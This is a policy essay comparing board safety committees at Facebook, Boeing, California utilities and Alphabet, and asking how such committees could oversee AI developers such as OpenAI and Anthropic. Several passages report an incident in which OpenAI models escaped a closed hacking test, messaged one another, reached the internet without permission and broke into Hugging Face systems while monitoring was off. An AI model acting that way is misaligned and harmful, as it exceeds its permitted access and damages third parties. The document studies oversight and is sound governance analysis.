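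The utilities sought the certificates and received them. PG&E applied in August 2019, within weeks of the law's passage, with a letter that addressed each condition and a sworn statement that its information was accurate. This shows that a financial reward can work well, but also that the process relies heavily on documents. PG&E's board already had a committee for safety and nuclear operations when the Camp Fire started, so the law did not introduce the idea there. The directors' lack of safety experience may have been a bigger problem. Utility Dive reported in 2019 that regulators wanted details of the safety qualifications of PG&E's directors, ten of whom had just joined, after consultants recommended adding such qualifications to the board.

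The later record is mixed. PG&E's equipment started a fire in 2020 that killed four people and the Dixie Fire of 2021, which burned nearly a million acres. Since then the company has set its lines to cut power much faster when something touches them, and has buried or insulated many miles of wire. These measures probably reduced the danger, but they are part of prevention plans that regulators approve and customers pay for, and PG&E would have been under enormous pressure to adopt them even without a board committee.

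Southern California Edison's board had a safety committee, and the state renewed the company's safety certificate in December 2024. On January 7, 2025, the Eaton fire broke out near Altadena, outside Los Angeles, killing 19 people and destroying more than 9,000 buildings. Edison has said that its equipment may have been responsible, and suspicion has centered on an idle transmission line that last carried power in 1971. The federal government sued the company in September 2025.

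If the idle line caused the fire, the right question would have been which unused lines were still standing and why, and a director could have asked it without any engineering knowledge. The fire shows that a utility can satisfy all seven conditions and still be suspected of causing one of the most destructive fires in the state's history. It does not prove that the committee was useless, because one fire in a very dry and windy week is little evidence of how many others Edison avoided.

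The certificate also limits Edison's repayments to the fund for the Eaton fire to roughly $4 billion, even if regulators conclude that it acted unreasonably. The claims could be several times as much. The law therefore gives utilities a reason to set up a safety committee, but it also makes a disaster cheaper for their shareholders. Lawmakers accepted this because they feared that another bankruptcy would leave victims unpaid and the grid short of investment. In September 2025 they extended the arrangement with another $18 billion. Ball's proposal to shield certified AI developers from some lawsuits involves a similar trade, and the shield would have to be narrow to avoid the same problem.

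### Boeing's aerospace safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the model for 20 months (Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*). Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for breaching their duty of oversight. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and had no way to ensure that managers reported serious problems to it. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, refused to dismiss the suit, which closely resembled the one against Blue Bell.

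The directors settled two months later, and their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* describes this as the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in Delaware's courts, though the firm represented the shareholders and has an interest in promoting the figure. The families of those who died received none of this money, and because insurance covered the payment, it is a weak warning to other directors.

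Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* reports that Boeing's board formed an Aerospace Safety Committee after the second crash in 2019, though JD Supra's *Boeing Settles Shareholder Litigation* lists the committee's creation among the settlement's reforms. The settlement strengthened the committee by requiring the chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer to report to it. Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to add one such director within a year. Its bylaws would require an independent director to chair the board.

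Another reform gave Boeing employees an ombudsperson for five years. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* describes the role as a "neutral third party" for people who raise safety concerns and fear retaliation. But the ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, an executive, so a complaint about that officer, or about pressure from higher up, might never reach the committee. Facebook's assessor has a much better route to directors because the assessor meets them without managers present.

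On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, largely because the seats next to it were empty. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel months earlier to repair rivets, then closed it without putting back four bolts and left no record of the job. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems.

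The Aerospace Safety Committee was more than four years old by then. Although directors could not have known about the four bolts, they could have known that workers often broke the company's rules for recording removed parts, because investigators found such lapses going back about ten years. Either the committee did not hear about this or it did not get the problem fixed. Congress had ordered an expert panel after the crashes, and in February 2024 the panel reported that senior managers and other employees had very different views of Boeing's safety culture. A committee that hears mainly from senior managers will tend to adopt their view.

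Still, the committee may have prevented other failures. The crashes came from the design of a flight control system, while the panel came loose because of careless factory work. Boeing could have improved the safety of its designs while neglecting safety in manufacturing. It also faced a pandemic, heavy debts and the loss of many experienced workers in those years. The accident is good evidence that a committee with expert members was not enough at Boeing, but not that Boeing would have been as safe without it.

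### Alphabet's risk and compliance committee

Alphabet's case matters most for AI, since its subsidiary Google trains frontier models. In 2021, two Michigan pension funds sued Alphabet's executives and directors over the antitrust cases that governments had brought against Google. The funds argued that these leaders had exposed the company to huge penalties by failing to make it obey competition law. On May 30, 2025, the funds' lawyers filed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance.

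Alphabet's settlement creates a board committee for risk and compliance, which takes over work from the audit committee. Below it, a group of senior vice presidents would deal with regulatory issues and report to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Another group would bring together product managers and compliance specialists. Alphabet must keep these changes for at least four years. Unlike the Facebook order, the settlement is between the company and its shareholders, so no regulator receives regular reports under it. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

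The new committee's remit probably includes AI where laws apply to it, because the committee oversees compliance and Google must comply with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The remit may not include dangers that no law yet covers. Because the committee arose from antitrust claims, it could easily spend its time on search and advertising, where Alphabet faces large and immediate penalties. In 2024 an investor, Trillium Asset Management, asked shareholders to add responsibility for AI to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee. Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, and it failed.

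In its study of developers' safety frameworks, published half a year after the settlement, SaferAI still gave Google very little credit for board oversight of AI risk. The Accord now commits Google to an independent committee for its model controls, and the risk and compliance committee would be an obvious choice for that work. Its charter would then need to mention models explicitly, and at least some members would need to know about them. It is much too early to judge what the committee has achieved on antitrust, let alone on AI.

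### Comparing the four committees

| | Facebook | California utilities | Boeing | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | FTC order, 2019 | State law, 2019 | Board decision, 2019, and settlement, 2021 | Settlement, 2025 |
| Protected members | Yes, by a two-thirds vote | No | No | None announced |
| Expertise | Outside assessor | Members with safety experience | Three expert directors on the board | Compliance staff |
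| Regulator sees reports | Yes, the assessor's | Yes, a quarterly summary | Not under the settlement | Not under the settlement |
| Money at stake | Penalties for breaking the order | Much higher costs after a fire without a certificate | One payment by insurers | Promised spending |

Four cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, and the companies differ in almost everything else. Facebook, Boeing and PG&E had each just been through the worst episode in their history, so some improvement was likely whatever their boards did. But they probably had deeper problems than most companies, which would make any committee look ineffective. The sample is also unrepresentative, because an AI law would apply to developers with good records as well as bad ones.

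The outside reports look like the most valuable feature. The FTC received the assessor's findings on Facebook in 2021 without having to wait for another scandal. At Boeing, by contrast, the public learned how badly the factory kept its records only after an accident, although the aviation regulator had inspectors there and should have known more. But reports help only if somebody acts on them. California's regulators were receiving the utilities' quarterly summaries before the Eaton fire. The FTC began questioning Meta soon after it received the first assessment, but took almost two years to propose any changes to the order. An AI developer would have replaced its models several times by then.

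Facebook agreed to protect committee members from its controlling shareholder, Mark Zuckerberg, in a $5 billion settlement with the government, which had most of the bargaining power. The protection is untested, because Zuckerberg has not publicly tried to remove a committee member for doing the job. Neither Boeing nor Alphabet gave its committee similar protection when negotiating with private shareholders. This suggests that AI developers are unlikely to offer it voluntarily, and that lawmakers who want it will have to require it.

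California's financial incentive was the quickest way to get committees set up, but it rewards a company for having a committee even if the company ignores its advice. Regulators could instead tie the reward to the quarterly reports and withhold the certificate from a utility that keeps ignoring its committee's recommendations. An AI regulator could attach similar conditions to a license or a liability shield.

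None of the published terms gives a committee the right to stop anything. The order does not let Facebook's directors hold back a product, the California law does not let a safety committee shut down a power line, and the Boeing settlement did not let its committee halt deliveries. The FTC's plan to freeze Meta's new products came closest, but it would have given that power to the assessor. These committees therefore provide evidence only about directors who could ask, recommend and report. Evidence about committees that can also halt a release has to come from AI developers.

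## Who controls the committee at an AI developer

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice and met no resistance. But OpenAI's worst known safety failure happened during internal testing, mostly with a model the company never meant to release. It is still unclear whether the directors had heard any of the earlier warnings. The chief executive also sits on the board that chooses the committee's members. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, founders have even more say over the directors who are supposed to oversee them.

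### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year after creating it (Carrier Management, 2024). Leike complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety.

Later that month, OpenAI announced a new safety committee. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) lists its members as Sam Altman, the chief executive, and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review the safety of his own company's decisions, and could then vote on the committee's recommendations as a director. One financial analyst expected the committee to help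 streamline product development, although safety committees do not usually have that purpose.

The committee became more independent that September, after a 90-day review of OpenAI's practices. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. But in the announcement, OpenAI gave this role to the committee "along with the full board" and did not say who would prevail if the two disagreed.

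### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a business under it. To turn that business into a public benefit corporation, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that idea after both offices intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments.

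The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's, and its chair "will not be a director on the PBC Board" (public benefit corporation). The chair may still attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors.

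Another clause requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", and the same rule applies to the committee's decisions.

This clause responds directly to Armour and Gordon's objection that loyal directors will accept risks that fall on other people. In the invented example of a release that adds $10 billion to a company's value, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $10 billion. They could still favor the release on other grounds, and executives can still argue that haste serves the mission, for instance because a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first.

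The agreement is binding, and neither side can end it alone. A court in San Francisco hears disputes. Shareholders have little reason to enforce a rule that requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests, so enforcement depends on the attorneys general. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

The agreement requires OpenAI to notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but not before it replaces a member. The nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors, including Altman, choose their fellow directors. Nearly all of them also sit on the company's board, so they oversee decisions they helped make. They must take annual training on the separate duties of each role, and the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver it. The agreement also required the nonprofit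 to have, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter who does not sit on the company's board.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano is a prominent researcher on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and led work on it at OpenAI until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

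Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and because he could offer expertise to the committee. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

Few directors could question OpenAI's engineers as closely as Christiano, and he seems unlikely to be compliant. If he stays off the company's board, he should also count as the second separate director under Delaware's version of the commitment. But California's version refers to a "current" director, which, read strictly, means someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

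### What the committee did in 2026

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticized OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had held up other releases by asking for more information, and that nobody had objected. The coalition could not establish when or why the committee had intervened. Still, the testimony is better evidence that a committee will act than anything in the bank studies, where risk committee chairs said they seldom disagreed with managers.

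Two months later, OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment during a test of hacking skill and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its products. The main model involved was for internal research only, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw AI agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's technical report, recounts that on June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". In early July the activity crashed an internal service. The security team fixed it, and testing resumed within days. The managers who handled the crash did not understand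 the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until July 20.

A director who knew about the crash could have asked whether anyone had seen similar behavior before, but whether any director knew is not public. OpenAI concedes that some early signs should have triggered a faster response and that staff did not escalate them properly. Its account does not mention the committee, but a spokesperson said in July that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

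Two employees wrote the warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed before the break-in. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI's later account supports them on an important point, because its monitoring system was not running on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

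The employees complained to the people setting the schedule. Unless someone else told the committee, its directors could have learned of the complaint only from the executives who had rejected it. Facebook's privacy committee reduces this problem by meeting an outside assessor without managers present.

OpenAI also changed how it assesses its most serious risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and later added the company's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed and that the people in charge of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work among senior staff by subject, and their disagreement is partly about what to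 call this arrangement.

It matters to the committee whether somebody combines the separate risks into one assessment for the directors, as the chief risk officer does at a large bank. The agreements with the attorneys general do not explicitly give OpenAI's committee a say in who runs the safety teams, unlike the EU's rule on heads of risk at banks.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was worried about the July incident and the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra. Not For Private Gain notes that the large run restarted on August 28, two days after OpenAI had described it as still on hold.

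A second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. By then the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Both pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, so somebody with authority took the danger seriously. But in its August account, OpenAI presents the first pause as its own decision and does not credit the committee. If managers chose to pause, that reflects well on them but is little evidence of whether the directors could have forced them to.

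### Does its power cover training and internal use?

Halting a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. To prevent it, the committee would have needed a say in how the company tests unreleased models.

The California agreement does not make clear whether the committee can halt a training run. The committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", and the company must give it the right to approve actions relating to safety. It can also require "mitigation measures", "up to and including" halting a release. Those measures could easily include switching on the monitoring system during a test, but halting a release is the only drastic one that the agreement names. A lawyer for the committee could argue that halting a training run is just another way to reduce risk. The company's lawyer could answer that "up to and including" makes halting a release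 the strongest measure allowed, and that stopping research goes beyond it. The contract between the nonprofit and the company might settle the point, as might the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, but OpenAI had published neither when Not For Private Gain wrote.

OpenAI's internal rules leave most decisions to managers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". If a model under development crosses the "Critical" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. Managers choose these safeguards too.

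Since July, OpenAI has given staff clearer rules for stopping work. When the most serious alerts go off, the people on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Part-time directors could not react that quickly, but they could review decisions to restart, which usually allow more time. After the crash in early July, the decision to resume testing was probably the last good opportunity to ask what had happened.

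Such a review would be easier if developers had to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for this requirement, though the company admits that a rigorous version is still an aspiration. In November, OpenAI also let four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains. Directors who could read the documentation and question the assessors privately would learn far more about training than they can from a briefing before a release.

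### The critics' assessment and OpenAI's answers

In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain coalition checked OpenAI's record against 20 commitments in the two agreements. Its reviewers work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but their ratings are fairly restrained. They found OpenAI compliant on five commitments, including the committee's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance on eight more. They rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three and rated the other four partial, uncertain or pending.

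One of the three was the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The critics see the July incident and others as reason to doubt that the company puts safety first in practice. They may be right, but the duty would be hard to enforce on that evidence. An executive who pushed for faster testing could say that learning what a model can do is part of developing it safely.

Their second concern was the nonprofit's resources for oversight. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but the critics found no public sign that it had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is strange because the nonprofit has a committee that can overrule the company on safety.

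The company must give the nonprofit the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision. The directors are therefore partly to blame if the committee has no staff of its own.

The third concern was independence. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily passes the usual test. But the critics say a majority of directors have business ties to OpenAI or financial interests in the industry. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

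The critics also accuse OpenAI of weakening its written promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to the critics, these rules omit the *Preparedness Framework*'s promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical capability. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the new rules but may not be able to penalize it for breaking the stricter old ones.

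OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, says that the two documents together describe the company's practices, and that OpenAI will keep using the older one even where it goes beyond the law. Separating legal duties from voluntary ones is reasonable, but it leaves the promise about stopping development voluntary, and that promise would matter most to a committee trying to stop a training run.

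OpenAI has acted on some of the other complaints. It said in August that it would update the *Preparedness Framework*, which it had not revised since April 2025. Christiano's appointment, which came after the critics had finished writing, added the kind of director they had asked for. The critics also want the annual public report that the agreements require to disclose what the committee knew before July and what staff it has.

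### What happened when the board dismissed Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this and answered to no shareholders. But within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. After five days the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and later served on the safety committee.

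OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff and the investor who supported him. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites this episode as a reason not to assume that an AI company's governing documents show who holds power in practice.

Altman's dismissal is an imperfect precedent for a safety committee. A law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. The directors also said very little about their reasons, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. And removing a popular chief executive put everybody's job and shares at risk, whereas delaying a release by a few weeks does not. The committee can probably win many arguments that matter less to the staff. The precedent would be more relevant if the committee refused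 a release that Altman considered essential to the company's survival.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has tried to protect its whole board, not just one committee, from commercial pressure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's rules are meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust's special shares give it no vote on other matters put to shareholders as a whole.

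The seven founders control most of those other matters. A company they own holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes, which also lets them choose the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, are both founders and directors. Anyone can now buy shares, but no one else will be able to outvote the founders (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

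If directors elected by the trust refused to approve a release, the founders could not vote them off the board by themselves. The trustees could, but they have no financial reason to. A safety committee made up of these directors would therefore be better protected than one at a company with an ordinary controlling shareholder. The full board could still change the committee's members, but the trust's directors are supposed to be a majority of the board too.

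This protection has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Altman had similar support from OpenAI's staff when he returned to the company. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but many also own valuable shares.

The founders' control could end. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they would lose their special vote if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remained in the company that holds the share. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its trustees might choose people who would run a large business sensibly but would not stop a release.

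None of this requires a board committee on safety. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed its shares in November, does not require one either, and it exempts Anthropic, as a "controlled company", from several of its other governance standards. Anthropic has instead given some safety decisions to the full board. For example, the October 2024 version of its main safety policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The Accord now also commits Anthropic to an independent committee, and the protection the trust offers will depend partly on which directors serve on that committee.

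### Founders at the other developers

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who could remove a director who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit | The existing directors | The other directors |
| Anthropic | The trust elects a majority, and the founders control the vote on the rest | The trust, for the directors it elected |
| Meta | Shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Zuckerberg, with some protection for the privacy committee |
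| Alphabet | Shareholders, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin have most of the votes | Page and Brin together |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Shareholders, but Elon Musk has most of the votes | Musk |
| Nvidia | Shareholders, with one vote per share | A majority of shareholders |

Zuckerberg and Musk run the companies they control, so they could choose the directors who review their own decisions. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019, but they remain directors and could replace the members of its new risk and compliance committee. The protection that the FTC required for Meta's privacy committee would not extend to a separate committee for AI models.

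Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4 percent of its shares and could not remove a director without the support of other investors. A committee there is therefore less dependent on him, but it still depends on shareholders, who want profit. Large funds also rarely vote against the management of a company that has made them a lot of money.

### Can directors refuse someone who can remove them?

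If a committee objects to releasing a model, a founder with most of the votes can replace its members at the next annual meeting, and often sooner. Both sides know this from the start, so the founder may pick agreeable people and the directors may never raise a serious objection. The committee could therefore lack the freedom to refuse even if the company has dismissed no one for years. If this is right, requiring a committee would do little to restrain the founders of Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX.

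The usual reply is that directors can harm a company that ignores them by resigning and saying why. Listed companies in the United States must report within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, and must publish any letter the director sends about it. OpenAI does not have this duty yet because its shares are not listed. But Christiano's resignation would attract attention anyway, because he has publicly estimated the chance of a catastrophe.

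To use invented numbers, suppose a public resignation would cost a developer $1 billion in lost customers and legal trouble. If the committee wants a two-week delay that would cost $200 million, managers should give in, because the resignation would cost more. If it wants them to abandon a model worth $20 billion, they would do better to accept the resignation. The threat of resignation can therefore win extra tests and short delays, but it is weakest when the company has most to gain by going ahead. A director can also carry it out only once, and the replacement may be easier to persuade.

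Publicity works only if directors explain themselves, which OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023. Directors also have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so one might struggle to describe what was wrong with an unreleased model. Departures can still have some effect. OpenAI announced its first safety committee within weeks of Leike's complaint, although it made Altman a member.

Directors may also refuse because they fear being held responsible. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from managers' decisions and could help OpenAI defend itself. Marcus wants the board held liable if it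 does nothing. In any such case, a director whose objections appeared in the minutes would be much safer than one who had gone along with the managers.

But penalties come after the harm, and oversight suits in Delaware rarely succeed. When Boeing's directors settled, their insurers paid. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors, so the attorneys general would probably have to bring the case.

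These forms of pressure are more useful when no single person can remove the directors. Kolter's committee got its delays when Altman had only one vote on the board, and two attorneys general now oversee the company's promises about the committee. Directors at Alphabet or SpaceX who wanted to stop a release would have to rely much more on their reputations and on the founders' fear of a scandal.

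## How a requirement could be written

If Congress extended Regulation YY, the Federal Reserve's rule for large banks, to AI developers unchanged, managers could lawfully release a dangerous model before the risk committee next met. A better clause would specify how soon staff must tell the directors about a danger and whether the directors can then stop the work. Most of the other drafting choices affect whether the directors know enough, and are independent enough, to act on the warning.

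### Which companies, and which board

A law could define the companies it covers by the computing power they use in training, by their revenue, or by whether their shares trade on an exchange. Computing power comes closest to measuring what a model can do, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as engineers get the same abilities from less computation. A revenue test spares small companies. Desai warns that outside assessment will leave gaps in the market if smaller firms can't afford it. But a revenue test also exempts a well-funded laboratory that trains a powerful model and sells nothing. California's SB 53 exempts such a laboratory from its main duties, which apply only to developers above both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. A law that covered only listed companies would leave out OpenAI.

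A threshold based on total spending on AI research would cover a laboratory with no sales, though accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research. The law should also say when a company stops being covered. Under Regulation YY, a bank holding company leaves the stricter tier only after its assets have stayed below $100 billion for four consecutive quarters, according to eCFR. A similar rule would stop a developer from dissolving its committee after a brief drop below the threshold.

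Google's models belong to Alphabet and xAI's to SpaceX, so the law must also specify which board needs the committee. The Federal Reserve faced a similar problem with foreign banks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk-committee requirements for foreign banking organizations* covers, among others, banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in US assets. If such a bank operates in the United States only through a US holding company, that company's board must have the committee. A bank with US branches may put the committee on its global board instead. In both cases, a chief risk officer must work inside the US business and report to the committee, and the parent must make sure the committee gets enough information.

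For AI developers, the parent company's board is probably the better place for the committee, since that board controls the money and can overrule the subsidiary. Its directors will have less time to spend on AI models, but a head of safety who works inside the AI business and reports directly to the committee would help.

### Who sits on the committee

Regulation YY requires only the chair to be independent. A stricter law could require every member to be independent, as Rule 10A-3 does for audit committees, and could disqualify people with ties to a controlling shareholder as well as those with ties to managers. This would exclude some of the people who know the company's models best, including its former researchers and large shareholders.

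A founder with most of the votes could still remove members who passed the test. The Facebook order requires a two-thirds vote for removal, but that doesn't stop a founder who has two-thirds of the votes. A law could instead require approval from a majority of the votes the founder does not hold. But that would also make it harder to remove a director who was bad at the job, and the other shareholders may care about profit more than the founder does. A milder option is to require the company to notify a regulator and give reasons before it replaces a member. Delaware already gets advance notice of significant governance changes at OpenAI, according to its Department of Justice, and a similar requirement could cover replacing committee members with little extra work.

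The full board can usually rewrite a committee's charter, so the committee's powers are more secure in the company's founding document, the certificate of incorporation. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law lets the certificate change how the board exercises its authority. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General uses this section for the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. Amending a certificate normally takes a shareholder vote as well as a board vote. This requirement protects a committee fairly well from the chief executive, but not from a founder who can win both votes.

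The main options for requiring expertise are to have one qualified member, set a standard for every member, or use advisers who are not directors. California's wildfire law, AB 1054, set a standard for every member but did not define "relevant safety experience". In its 2019 application, PG&E told the regulator that its directors had "deep technical and operational expertise" in areas such as gas pipelines and power lines. An AI law could be more specific and require one member who has tested or secured advanced models and another who has managed safety in a hazardous industry. Requiring technical knowledge of every member would leave most seats empty or fill them with competitors' former staff. The committee should also have its own budget for advisers, because one expert cannot follow every subject from biology to computer security.

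### What directors hear, and when

A committee that oversees only releases would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. The EU Code of Practice has the broadest scope. Its Measure 4.2, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a signatory proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Directors would not have time to review every training decision, but they could approve limits in advance and be told whenever a model crosses one or the company plans to restart work after a serious incident.

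Directors also need information that the chief executive has not filtered. The Accord sensibly makes engineers and auditors report to the committee. Regulation YY has a narrower rule that requires reviewers who are independent of a bank's funding staff to report serious liquidity problems in writing to the board or the risk committee. An AI law could also require the committee to meet privately with staff and with an outside evaluator, as Facebook's privacy committee does with its assessor. Desai suggests that evaluators state in their reports what they did not examine. A law could copy the Code's definition of an independent outsider as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. If applied strictly, that definition might exclude a firm that gets most of its income from one developer.

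Private meetings may make managers more guarded about what they write down. But if the committee hears only from managers, it may never learn of a warning they have rejected.

Four meetings a year are enough to review policies but far too few to approve releases. Regulation YY requires committees to meet "more frequently as needed" but doesn't specify who decides that a meeting is needed. A law could let any member, the head of safety or the outside evaluator call a meeting within three days. It could also let a single director on call order a short hold until the others can meet. Only a few limits should trigger an urgent meeting, because some alarms will be false and a committee that meets urgently every week will start to treat those meetings as routine.

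### The power to stop work

The weakest option is to give the committee a right to advise, which leaves the decision with managers. Under Regulation YY, senior managers approve a bank's new products without a vote by the risk committee. If a product could seriously affect liquidity, the managers must check that the risk is within the company's tolerance.

A law could go further and let the committee impose a delay of, say, 30 days, after which the full board would have to decide. This would give directors time to get a second opinion without letting three people end a project. OpenAI's committee has more power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it can halt systems it finds dangerous or take time to resolve ambiguities. A law that copied this power should say that it covers training runs and internal use, since OpenAI's agreement could be read as covering only releases.

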